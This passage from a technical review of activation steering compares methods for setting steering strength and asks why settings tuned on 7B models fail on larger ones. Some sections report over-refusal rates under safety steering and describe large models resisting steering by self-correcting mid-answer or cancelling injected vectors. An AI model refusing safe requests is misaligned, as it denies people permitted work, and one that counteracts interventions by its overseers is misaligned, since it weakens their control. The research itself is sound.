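| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 19.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 453.1 | 281.6 |

At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the residual stream's norm by a fifth nearly halved the perplexity and changed the behaviour score by less than two points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a stream with a fixed norm has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out other information.

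A more specific reason may be that rotation shrinks the original content of the residual stream. Rotating a stream from a right angle with the steering direction to a cosine of 0.7, while keeping its norm, shrinks that content to 71% of its length. Later layers still write updates sized for the original stream, so those updates are now larger relative to the content. Adding a vector to reach the same angle leaves the original content intact and makes the stream 1.4 times as long. This fits another of their results, that addition with a coefficient matched to each token did much less damage than rotation to the same strong angle.

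Their evidence on the norm isn't entirely consistent, though. When they used one coefficient for all tokens and then rescaled the steered stream to its original length, the rescaling made little difference. If the norm mattered as much as it seemed to in the rotation experiment, rescaling should have done visible harm here too. They conclude that the spread of angles between tokens also affects the result.

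The choice of norm mattered most at strengths that few engineers would want. A cosine of 0.3 already gave most of the gain, and there the choice of norm changed average perplexity by about 1%. Reaching that cosine takes a relative strength of about 0.31 if the activation starts at a right angle to the steering vector.

Measuring strength as an angle solves the problem of scale. When Aparin and Gaintseva calibrated a single coefficient for each model, Gemma needed a much wider search range than the others, whereas they could calibrate a fixed rotation in the same range for every model. But the same angle damaged some models more than others. With the norm preserved, a cosine of 0.5 multiplied perplexity by 19 in the 70B model and by 8 on average across all seven, so an angle that is barely tolerable on a small model may be too large on a big one.

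Vitenko's largest model, however, worked best at a higher strength than the small ones. The two studies differ in model family, vector, and how often they steer. Vitenko's method changes only about 3–5% of tokens, leaving many undisturbed tokens between interventions. An engineer who copies a relative strength therefore also has to copy the choice of steered tokens, since a strength of 1 that works at paragraph breaks could easily ruin the text if applied to every word.

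## Can a method set the coefficient by itself during generation?

Several methods calculate the coefficient for each token or take it from the model's activations, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one. Each still needs at least one other number, such as a maximum strength or a target angle, and researchers have often retuned that number for each model or task. In studies that compared an adaptive strength with a reasonable fixed one, the adaptive one improved accuracy by at most a few points.

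### Why the best coefficient depends on the prompt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to adapt the coefficient during generation. Their simplified model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next word. Adding the steering vector v with coefficient α changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv). They assume that each concept is a separate set of words, that a context contains words from only one concept, and that a word has one probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. They also assume perfect training, so the unsteered model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

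Let p(z | c) be the probability of word z after context c, and p_α(z | c) the same probability with steering. The theorem states that nearly every word has a single coefficient α*(c, z) at which its probability peaks:

p_α(z | c) rises while α < α*(c, z) and falls once α > α*(c, z)

The probability of target-concept words peaks at a larger coefficient than that of all other words, so unrelated words become less likely while target words are still becoming more likely. The peak depends on c as well as z, so a coefficient that suits one prompt can be too large for another.

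The reason lies in how steering reweights the words. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. The assumptions then imply

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · e^(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of the same product over all words. A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the steered distribution. That average climbs as α grows, and it eventually passes every word except those with the highest M.

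Take a made-up vocabulary of three words, and a steering vector that is the joyful context's h minus the neutral one's.

| Word | Probability in neutral context | Probability in joyful context |
|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| happy | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| table | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the neutral context, "happy" peaks at a coefficient of 1.23, with a probability of 0.62. In the joyful context, it peaks at 0.23. Using 1.23 in the joyful context would lower the probability of "happy" from 0.60 to 0.43, because "ecstatic" becomes more likely. The peaks are exactly 1 apart because the joyful context already differs from the neutral one by one steering vector.

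At very large coefficients, the simplified model puts all its probability on the words with the highest M. A real transformer's scores instead approach Norm(v)W, and the words that score highest at this limit generally have the highest M only when the vector is added at the final layer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theorem for twelve concepts on their eleven models. The probabilities of most words rose and then fell as predicted, although at early layers the words that followed this pattern were less often related to the concept. For whole generated texts, some of the mismatch with the theory came from the scoring. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" seemed to work, then fail, then work again. The judge model had counted gloomy words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the false early peak. An automatic search using the original judge's scores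 could have stopped at that peak.

These experiments support adapting the coefficient to the prompt, but they don't test a rule for doing it. They also don't show how the peak moves with model size, and the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters.

### Scaling by a probe's score

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a behaviour is present. Adaptive activation steering, or ACT, uses a probe to steer harder where the behaviour is missing. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give its rule as

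α_t = A · (1 − p_t + β)

where p_t is the probe's score for token t, between 0 and 1. With β at 0, A is the maximum coefficient. They copied A = 12 and β = 0 from the original method. A token with a score of 0.9 then gets a coefficient of 1.2, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 10.8. A simple probe adds very little computation per token.

The rule depends on the probe's accuracy. If a token already shows the behaviour but the probe scores it 0.1 instead of 0.9, the method steers nine times too strongly. If the probe makes the opposite mistake, a token that needs steering gets almost none. If the probe is overconfident and its scores are always near 0 or 1, the method steers either at close to full strength or hardly at all.

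In *PIXEL*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ACT on three models and two tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model prefers true answers over popular misconceptions, and BBQ checks whether it avoids answers based on social stereotypes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, ACT | BBQ, unsteered | BBQ, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 32.1 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
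| Qwen2 7B | 27.7 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.2 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 55.5 |

ACT made all three models more truthful but worse on BBQ. Ordinary contrastive activation addition improved every model on BBQ, so steering doesn't always hurt performance on that test. A misjudging probe, a badly chosen A, or the directions that ACT steers along could explain the losses. Yu and colleagues point to ACT's reliance on learned detectors and task-tuned settings, but don't separate these causes.

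Moving ACT to a larger model requires training a new probe, because the residual stream has a different width, and converting A to the new model's norm, as with any raw coefficient. The probe can't make this adjustment because its score stays between 0 and 1.

### Comparing the output with and without steering

Dynamic activation composition needs no probe. At each token, it runs the model once without steering and once with a trial coefficient, c_max. It keeps the likeliest words from both runs and measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. As Zhu and Zhu describe it, the coefficient is

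α_t = min(KL(p_unsteered ‖ p_trial), c_max)

The idea is that if the trial barely changes the prediction, the model is probably already doing what the engineer wants. But a small change can also mean that the trial was too weak, in which case the rule lowers the coefficient when it should raise it. For gentle steering, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength. Suppose a trial coefficient of 2 gives a divergence of 0.2 on a small model, and a larger model responds in the same way but has ten times the residual norm. The same trial is ten times weaker on the larger model, so the divergence is about 0.002. The rule then sets a coefficient a hundred times lower for the larger model, although it needs one ten times higher.

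Raw difference-of-means vectors would reduce the problem, because their length partly scales with the norm. With vectors of length 1, the engineer would have to rescale both the trial coefficient and the final one. Zhu and Zhu kept the original method's c_max of 2 on OLMo 3 7B, so it is unclear whether 2 suits that model.

This rule also adds computation, because each token needs an unsteered pass, a trial pass and, unless the coefficient reaches the cap, a third pass with the final value. On a large model, that could nearly triple the compute needed for generation.

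### Aiming for an angle

The methods in this group set a target angle for the steered activation and work out how to reach it.

COAST moves every steered token to the same cosine with the steering vector while keeping the stream's length. Many activations satisfy both conditions, and COAST picks the one that disturbs other features least. If x is the new direction, ĥ the old one and r the steering direction, all of length 1, it minimizes

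(x − ĥ)ᵀ Σ (x − ĥ), subject to r · x = γ

where γ is the target cosine. The matrix Σ comes from ordinary activations and makes changes count more along directions the model uses heavily. If Σ weighted all directions equally, this would be the plain rotation that Aparin and Gaintseva studied. Σ has one row and one column per entry of the stream, so it must be estimated afresh for each model, and doubling the width quadruples its size.

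PIXEL instead adds the shortest vector that reaches the target. It computes each token's coefficient with the same formula as Aparin and Gaintseva, but doesn't change tokens already at or past the target. The next table applies the rule to made-up activations, with a target cosine of 0.5 and a steering direction of length 1.

| Token | Norm | Cosine before | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| leans towards the behaviour | 50 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
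| already past the target | 50 | 0.6 | 0 |
| leans towards the behaviour, in a model with four times the norm | 200 | 0.2 | 73.1 |

The last token needs four times the coefficient of the first, and the formula computes it without tuning. COAST would instead pull the second token back from 0.6 to 0.5.

The user still has to choose the target cosine. Yu and colleagues used 0.85 and 0.9 in PIXEL, which for the first token mean relative strengths of about 1.4 and 1.8. Those strengths are far larger than in ordinary steering, and Aparin and Gaintseva saw text collapse at a cosine of 0.7 when they rotated every token. PIXEL's targets probably work because it steers at only one position, near the end of the prompt, so they are unsafe to copy into a method that steers throughout generation.

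PIXEL also has to find that position. It tries every layer at the last prompt token, keeps the best layer or a run of neighbouring layers that help, and then checks the positions just before and after. A further step adjusts the steering direction to each question, which requires choosing a weight and a sign and collecting activations from two extra versions of the prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that the steered activation always reaches the target cosine, but this follows directly from how they choose α and doesn't show whether the model's behaviour improves.

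### Taking the size from the model's own activations

A model's activations during successful answers can also show how strongly to steer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, let a model answer up to 4,000 questions and record its activity with a sparse autoencoder. They select features that are more active when the answer is right and set each feature's coefficient to

α_i = average activation of feature i over the successful answers

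CorrSteer steers by adding α_i times the feature's direction. The coefficient stays the same for every prompt, so it doesn't address the problem in the theorem. But CorrSteer replaces the manual search and measures strength in the units of the model being steered.

Cho and colleagues checked the calculated size on Gemma 2 2B by multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor. All figures are percentages.

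| Factor | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

The calculated size is a sensible place to stop, since stronger steering brings no more refusals of harmful requests. There isn't much room for error, because the model collapses at twice that size. Even at the calculated size (a factor of 1), the model refuses more than a fifth of safe requests, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that over-refusal stays low.

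The method must also combine a feature's activations across the many tokens of an answer into one value. Cho and colleagues normally take the highest activation. For long maths answers this made the coefficients too large for stable steering, so they used the average instead. On the harmful requests, however, averaging cut refusals to zero. Even with averaging, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 54.4% to 40.3% in the version that steers one feature per layer, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a solution need different steering.

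CorrSteer adds less than 0.1% overhead to generation, and the whole pipeline took about nine minutes for 4,000 samples on one GPU. The obstacle to using it on a larger model is that it needs an autoencoder already trained for that model.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, avoid autoencoders. Their method, AUSteer, picks at most 100 individual entries inside the attention heads or MLPs and changes each in proportion to its current value:

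x' = x + γx

If an entry is usually higher for correct answers, γ is a global factor α times the share of example pairs in which it is higher, and if the entry is usually lower, γ is negative. The push therefore grows with the activation, in any model and for any input. But the best α ranged from 8 to 100 depending on the task and model, so α still needed tuning despite the automatic scaling.

### Changing the number of layers instead

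Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, leave the coefficient alone and vary how many layers they steer. Their method, DIRECTER, makes a model pay more attention to its instructions. It doesn't add a vector to the residual stream. It multiplies the attention keys of the instruction's tokens, which determine how much attention they receive, by 100. For each new token, it then goes through these steps:

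1. Run the model without steering and note the probability of the likeliest next word.
2. Run it again with all layers steered.
3. Accept the steered result if its top word had at least half the noted probability in the unsteered run.
4. Otherwise, drop the half of the layers that matter least and try again. If no layers are left, use the unsteered result.

Suppose the three most likely words have unsteered probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The threshold is then 0.25. If steering all 32 layers makes the third word the most likely, the method rejects the result and tries 16 layers. If that makes the second word the most likely, the method accepts the result. If the second word's unsteered probability had been only 0.20, no change in the most likely word could have passed, so the method would have skipped steering for that token.

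At worst, a 32-layer model needs six steered passes on top of the unsteered one, and an 80-layer model needs seven. Skipping keeps the average far lower. Kang and Kim measured about 20% more time per token and 16% lower throughput on Llama 3.1 8B. The method also has to rank the layers before generation starts, based on how strongly steering each one disturbs the model's attention.

The remaining settings are the multiplier of 100 and the threshold of one half. The multiplier hardly matters, since results were stable from 10 to 100,000. The threshold is a ratio of probabilities, so the residual norm doesn't affect it. But when a model strongly favours one word, fewer alternatives pass the threshold, and steering acts less often.

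### Do these rules beat a well-tuned fixed coefficient?

A fair test would put the same effort into tuning the fixed coefficient and the adaptive rule, but PIXEL compares its rule with a fixed coefficient that was never tuned. When Yu and colleagues replaced the calculated strength with a fixed α of 1, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 46.3% to 35.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 37.3% to 29.5% on Qwen2 7B. Their steering vector has a length of about 1.4, while Bhandari and Wade measured a mean activation norm of 267 in the closely related Qwen2.5 7B. If Qwen2 7B is similar, the fixed version had a relative strength of about 0.005, which is close to no steering.

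Zhu and Zhu's comparison on OLMo 3 7B is unfair in the other direction, because they tuned the layer and strength of constant steering but took the maximum strengths for ACT and dynamic activation composition from other papers. They also tested a simpler method that steers only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four. Constant steering and the adaptive rules often changed behaviour more than these short interventions, but none of them consistently did better on both behaviour and general ability.

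Steering fewer tokens usually requires more strength at each. Zhu and Zhu derive an approximate exchange rate:

strength at one token = strength at many tokens × (total attention those tokens receive / attention the one token receives)

If five tokens receive equal attention, steering one of them at a strength of 0.5 can replace steering all five at 0.1. On OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by the formula matched the attention output better than the other strengths tried. But the formula doesn't predict which strength produces the best behaviour, so the strength was still chosen by testing.

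The evidence that adapting helps is better for DIRECTER. Kang and Kim compared it with six versions that steered a constant number of layers, from 1 to 32. On instruction following with Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model scored 77.5% and DIRECTER scored 81.8%. Steering one or two layers throughout generation helped slightly, but steering many made performance much worse. All six versions kept the multiplier at 100, so a constant setting with a lower multiplier might have come closer to DIRECTER's score.

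AUSteer keeps most of its gain without adaptation. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised average accuracy over five tasks from 78.2% to 84.0%. Accuracy was still 83.0% with the same γ for every selected entry, and 82.1% with a constant vector in place of γx. CorrSteer beat contrastive activation addition on MMLU by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 2B (55.5% against 55.1%), and both methods varied by more than that between runs. CorrSteer did much better on refusing harmful requests, with 73.8% against 43.1%, but the contrastive method's results had a standard deviation of 29 points, so its fixed vector may just have been badly scaled in some runs.

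### Which settings carried over to larger models?

| Method | Settings that remain | Models tested | How the researchers set them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | A, β, layers, probe | 7B–8B | Zhu and Zhu copied A and β to OLMo 3 7B |
| Dynamic activation composition | trial strength, layer | OLMo 3 7B | trial strength copied from the original |
| COAST | target angle, layer | 1.7B–32B | tuned for each model and task |
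| PIXEL | target cosine, layer, position, adjustment weight | 7B–8B | cosines of 0.85 and 0.9, layer and position searched |
| CorrSteer | choice of features, highest or average reading | 2B and 8B | coefficients recalculated for each model |
| AUSteer | α, number of entries | 7B–70B | tuned for each task in the main experiments |
| DIRECTER | multiplier, threshold | 1B–14B | same values for every task |

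None of these studies tuned an adaptive rule for the residual stream on a small model and then tested whether the same settings worked as well on a much larger model as settings tuned for that model. COAST covers a wide range of sizes, but Zhu and Zhu chose among five angles from 10° to 90° separately for each of the four models, so we can't tell from their results whether one angle would have worked for all of them.

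The closest thing to a test of reusing a setting across models comes from the attention methods. Kang and Kim compared DIRECTER with SpotLight, which adjusts attention until the instructions receive a target share of it. SpotLight's recommended share of 0.3 made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse than it did without steering, so they lowered the share to 0.1 and used that value on other models too. The table gives accuracy at following instructions.

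| Model | Unsteered | SpotLight at 0.1 | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3% | 60.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.9% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.6% | 81.7% | 83.5% |

The share tuned on an 8B model helped a 7B model, did nothing for the 14B model and slightly hurt the two smallest. DIRECTER improved all four, though barely at 1B, and Kang and Kim report that its threshold was also stable across model sizes. A check on the output may therefore transfer between models better than a target for the model's internals. Kang and Kim also found that the same check reduced the damage from SpotLight and another attention method at their original settings. In principle, an engineer could add the check to ordinary residual-stream steering, but it would require an unsteered pass for every token.

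The only evidence at 70 billion parameters comes from AUSteer. Feng and colleagues ran it on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, where it raised accuracy on three commonsense tests by 0.6 to 1.8 points over the unsteered model. They didn't include a fixed coefficient in that comparison, and they still recommend a sweep for new tasks.

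## Why do settings tuned on 7B models fail on larger ones?

A setting copied from a 7B model can fail on a larger one because the residual norm or the number of layers differs, so the same coefficient or layer index may amount to a different intervention. The larger model may also be harder to steer. Choosing a new coefficient or layer fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

The evidence for the first explanation is much stronger. Studies disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to steer, and those with the clearest trends didn't match the strength of steering across models. One 70B model visibly corrects itself under steering, but it succeeds in only 3.8% of its answers.

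### How the two explanations differ

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steered outputs into under-steered, successful and over-steered. As the coefficient rises, the under-steered share falls and the over-steered share grows, so the success rate climbs to a peak and then drops. If the same settings amount to a different intervention on a larger model, this peak moves to a different coefficient but is no lower. The peak is lower if the larger model is more resistant to steering, so no coefficient works as well as the best one did on the small model.

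Comparing two models at a single coefficient can't show whether the larger one is resistant to steering or just needs a larger coefficient. Suppose steering succeeds in 80% of a 7B model's answers at a coefficient of 2, but in only 20% of a 70B model's answers at the same coefficient. If the 70B model reaches 80% at a coefficient of 8, the copied coefficient was too small. If it never gets past 25% before its text becomes incoherent, it may be resistant to steering, although a bad layer or a poor vector could produce the same result.

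The best coefficient can differ widely between models. For one of the methods in that study, the useful coefficients for Llama 3.2 3B were more than 20 times smaller than those for the other two models. An engineer who used the Llama coefficient on either of those models would see almost no effect and might conclude that the model can't be steered.

### Llama 2: most of the drop comes between 7B and 13B

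The usual evidence for resistance comes from the refusal experiments that Ali and colleagues ran on the three chat versions of Llama 2. Steering one layer at a time, they recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed on questions with two answer choices. The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. They summarized this with the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

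where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

The formula has three fitted numbers and describes three models, so it could match almost any three values that fall and then level off. A close fit is therefore no evidence for an exponential law. The formula also fails for models smaller than the ones it was fitted to. For a 1B model, it predicts a change in probability of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

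Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. Their results don't fit this explanation well. The effect falls by 0.12 from 7B to 13B, which adds only 8 layers, but by just 0.01 from 13B to 70B, which adds 40.

They also did not match the strength of the intervention across the three model sizes. They rescaled the vectors to their average length within each model, but not to the residual norm, so the strength relative to that norm could differ between models. They list a stronger vector and steering at several layers as future experiments, so nobody knows whether the 13B model would have reached 0.21 with a larger coefficient.

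Another result gives a direct reason to doubt that Llama 2 13B resists steering in general. Panickssery and colleagues raised the probability of corrigible answers in the same chat model by 0.26, with a coefficient of 1 at one layer. The small effect on refusal may be due more to the behavior being steered than to the model's size.

### OLMo 2 and Pythia point in opposite directions

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 2 32B in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They wanted examples of bad answers for training safety detectors, so they steered the models towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers that contradict a given text. They built vectors for each concept in four ways, then generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts at each of ten coefficients.

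Every answer was scored for the target behaviour, coherence and variety of wording, and the three scores were combined. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, and the 32B model in 2. The other 6 showed no clear difference. Size and score were negatively correlated in 14 of the 16, but with only two sizes this just means that the smaller model had the higher average.

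Both models received the same raw coefficients, from 0.1 to 1.0, with no adjustment for the residual norm. These coefficients may have been milder for the 32B model, since its coherence was less correlated with them. With vectors rescaled to length 1, the correlation between coefficient and coherence was −0.46 for hallucination and −0.63 for sycophancy in the 7B model, but only −0.18 and −0.10 in the 32B model. This could happen if the same vector were shorter relative to the larger model's residual stream. But noisier scores would also weaken the correlation, and a model that is harder to steer would also stay coherent, so the norms would have to be measured to settle the question.

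Deshpande and colleagues also steered every layer, partly because this had worked in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which adds a vector after each layer and multiplies them all by one coefficient. Additions at many layers accumulate. When Deshpande and colleagues steered the 7B model at a single layer instead, they used coefficients from 7 to 19, and the best of these, 9, produced about as good a detector as 0.7 at every layer. In a deeper model, the same coefficient is applied at more layers, which could offset a larger norm or more than offset it.

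The experiment therefore shows that one grid of coefficients suited OLMo 2 7B better than OLMo 2 32B, but not whether the 32B model would still do worse with a grid chosen for it. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to the OLMo models.

The Pythia family seems to show the reverse. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used short prompts whose next word is one of two answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia". Billa steered the models by adding the difference between the average activations for the two answers, then measured how much the target word's probability rose.

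| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

In the first row, Billa counts a concept as steerable if the logit lens gives the right word for more than 10% of prompts at some layer, a test that involves no steering. The row rises up to 2.8B and then levels off, which shows that Pythia models hold more concepts in a form the output layer can read as they grow to that size.

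The second row does come from steering, and its trend is much weaker. Billa points out that the effect more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly all of that increase comes between 160M and 410M. The 410M model has the highest average of all five. A very small model may not represent some of the concepts well enough to be steered towards them. The largest model here has 6.9 billion parameters, so the results can't show what happens when a setting tuned on a 7B model is used on a 70B one.

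### Seventeen models from 0.6B to 72B

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* is the broadest comparison, covering 17 models from five families. Its initial finding that scores rose with model size in Qwen3 came from a simple method that used raw vectors, a fixed layer and coefficient, and a score based on the probability of the target concept's first token.

They then changed three things. They set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm. They replaced the score with the difference in log-probability between the target concept's words and a matched concept's words. They chose the layer and strength on three quarters of the 24 concepts, tested the choice on the remaining quarter, and rotated the quarters until they had tested every concept.

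The corrected effect was clearly above zero in all 17 models. For models with 24B parameters or more, the researchers used a coarser grid of two depths and three strengths to save computing time.

| Family | Effect with the fine grid | Effect with the coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5 | – | 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
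| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B), 17.8 (14B) | – |

The test for a trend used only the five Qwen3 models with the fine grid. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, that is a rise of about 1.4, compared with an average effect of 12. At the ends of the interval, the effect would fall by 0.5 or rise by 3.3 over the same range. Taken at face value, the result rules out a steep decline and is consistent with a modest rise.

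The interval is probably too narrow, though. The researchers calculated it by resampling the concepts, so it reflects how far the slope depends on the choice of concepts but not the differences between training runs. Those differences are large, since the effect is 17.2 in the 1.7B model and only 6.9 in the 4B model. An ordinary regression through the five averages gives almost the same slope, 0.30, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3.

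In the study's second analysis, which used three test prompts per concept instead of six, the slope was again +0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05. The researchers attribute the wider interval to the smaller number of prompts. But halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide. With the wider interval, the effect could have disappeared or more than doubled between 0.6B and 14B without the study detecting it. Even with the narrower one, the researchers estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of 0.3.

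That second analysis was meant to find the source of the false trend. It used the same contrast score and 24 concepts, and tested all four combinations of raw or normalized strength with a fixed or tuned operating point. None showed a significant trend. With raw strength and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

The researchers conclude that correcting any one of the three choices is enough to remove the trend. Their experiment shows this directly only for the score, because all four combinations use the better score. To test the other two corrections separately, they would have had to keep the original first-token score and change only the strength or only the operating point.

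Their explanation of the trend has a related problem. They write that the residual norm grows with model size, but that would make a fixed coefficient weaker in larger models and produce a decline, while the simple method produced a rise. The norms they measured, and the raw vector's share of them, also did not change steadily across the Qwen3 sizes, so these changes can't easily produce a steady rise by themselves. The first-token score is the more likely source of the rise.

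The steering effect falls from 11.0 at 8B to 4.5 at 70B in Llama 3, and from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B in Qwen3, but it doesn't fall in Gemma 2. The falls may mean that larger models resist steering, but they could also come from the search grid, which becomes coarser at the same point. The fine grid went down to a quarter of the residual norm, while the coarse grid stopped at half, so it would have missed the peak for any large model that works best below half.

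That is plausible, because useful strengths can be much lower. In one example from the study, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a fluent story set in Paris at a relative strength of 0.2 but only repeated "Paris" and "France" at 0.35. The contrast score doesn't measure whether the text is readable, so the study shows that steering still changes word probabilities at 70B but gives little evidence about whether it still produces good text.

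### Models that correct themselves in mid-answer

A better test of resistance would match the effect of steering across models instead of the coefficient. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* comes close to this. It asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics with sparse autoencoder features. For example, a model had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions.

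For each feature, they looked for the strength at which a model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering. The steering was therefore about equally damaging in every model, whatever its norm, so a coefficient copied from one model to another can't explain the differences between the models.

A judge model then looked for answers that openly restarted, for example with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all answers. The other four models, from 2B to 27B, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Steering the 70B model with 62 directions built from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, similar to the earlier 3.8%, so the autoencoder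 features weren't the cause.

The gap between the 70B model and the rest may not come from size. The researchers steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth, which left 47 later layers to respond to the steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at 59%, which left only 13. They chose the 70B layer because the corrections there were clearer. They also tested only two model families, and they say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

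A control experiment tested whether the model detects the vector itself or just reads its own off-topic text. With steering switched off, the 70B model was given the off-topic openings of steered answers. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. So the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less successful.

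It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction, because the steering continues. On a separate scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no opening supplied, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 when the model continued after its own correction. The researchers conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the recovery, and that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

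However, the comparison favours the third condition, because the researchers included only successful corrections, in which a later attempt was better than the first. This selection may account for some of the unexplained half.

There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to these corrections. The researchers found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off during steering reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. Most corrections still happened without the 26 features, so they are at most part of the mechanism.

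Self-correction can't explain any of the failed transfer in the Llama 2 results, because those models answered with a single letter and had no chance to start again. In longer answers, a self-correction rate of 3.8% is too low to make a working vector look useless. The rate may be even lower for the vectors engineers usually want. The researchers left out abstract features because models seldom treat them as abnormal, and a refusal or honesty vector is closer to those features than to a vector about body positions.

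Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. The increase was smaller in smaller models. A system prompt that asks for self-checking could therefore work against steering in a large model while having little effect on the small model used to choose the settings.

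### Cancellation that leaves no trace in the text

A model could also counteract a vector without writing anything unusual. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) ran a model with and without an injected vector and compared the two residual streams at each later layer. Their difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially over those layers, and the two streams became more alike.

In the first result, the difference shrinks along the vector, so later layers must be writing in the opposite direction. Ordinary dilution can't explain this because it leaves the vector's length unchanged.

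Later layers may cancel part of the added vector, which could explain why settings tuned on 7B models fail on larger ones, but nobody seems to have measured the rate of cancellation at several model sizes. If every layer left 95% of the vector, 38% would remain at the end of a 32-layer model steered at layer 13, after 19 more layers. Only 9% would remain at the end of an 80-layer model steered at layer 33, after 47 more. However, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models do similar work in smaller steps. If each layer of the 80-layer model also cancelled proportionally less, about the same share would remain in both models.

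*Detecting the Disturbance* also uses cancellation to explain why vectors injected at late layers have little influence on the output. But a late vector passes through fewer layers that could cancel it, so the study's other explanation, that too few layers remain to process the vector, fits better.

Larger models may also respond more abruptly to changes in their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions but changed quickly at their boundaries. These boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models.

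If the same holds at the middle layers, where engineers usually steer, a larger model's output would barely change over a range of coefficients and then change suddenly. A grid that doubles the coefficient at each step could go from no effect to broken text in one step. The engineer might conclude that the model is hard to steer, when the useful setting lies between two grid points.

### Post-training, longer answers and quantization

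Large and small chat models can differ in how much steering can increase a behaviour. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. They suggest this is because chat training had already pushed the models close to their maximum level of refusal.

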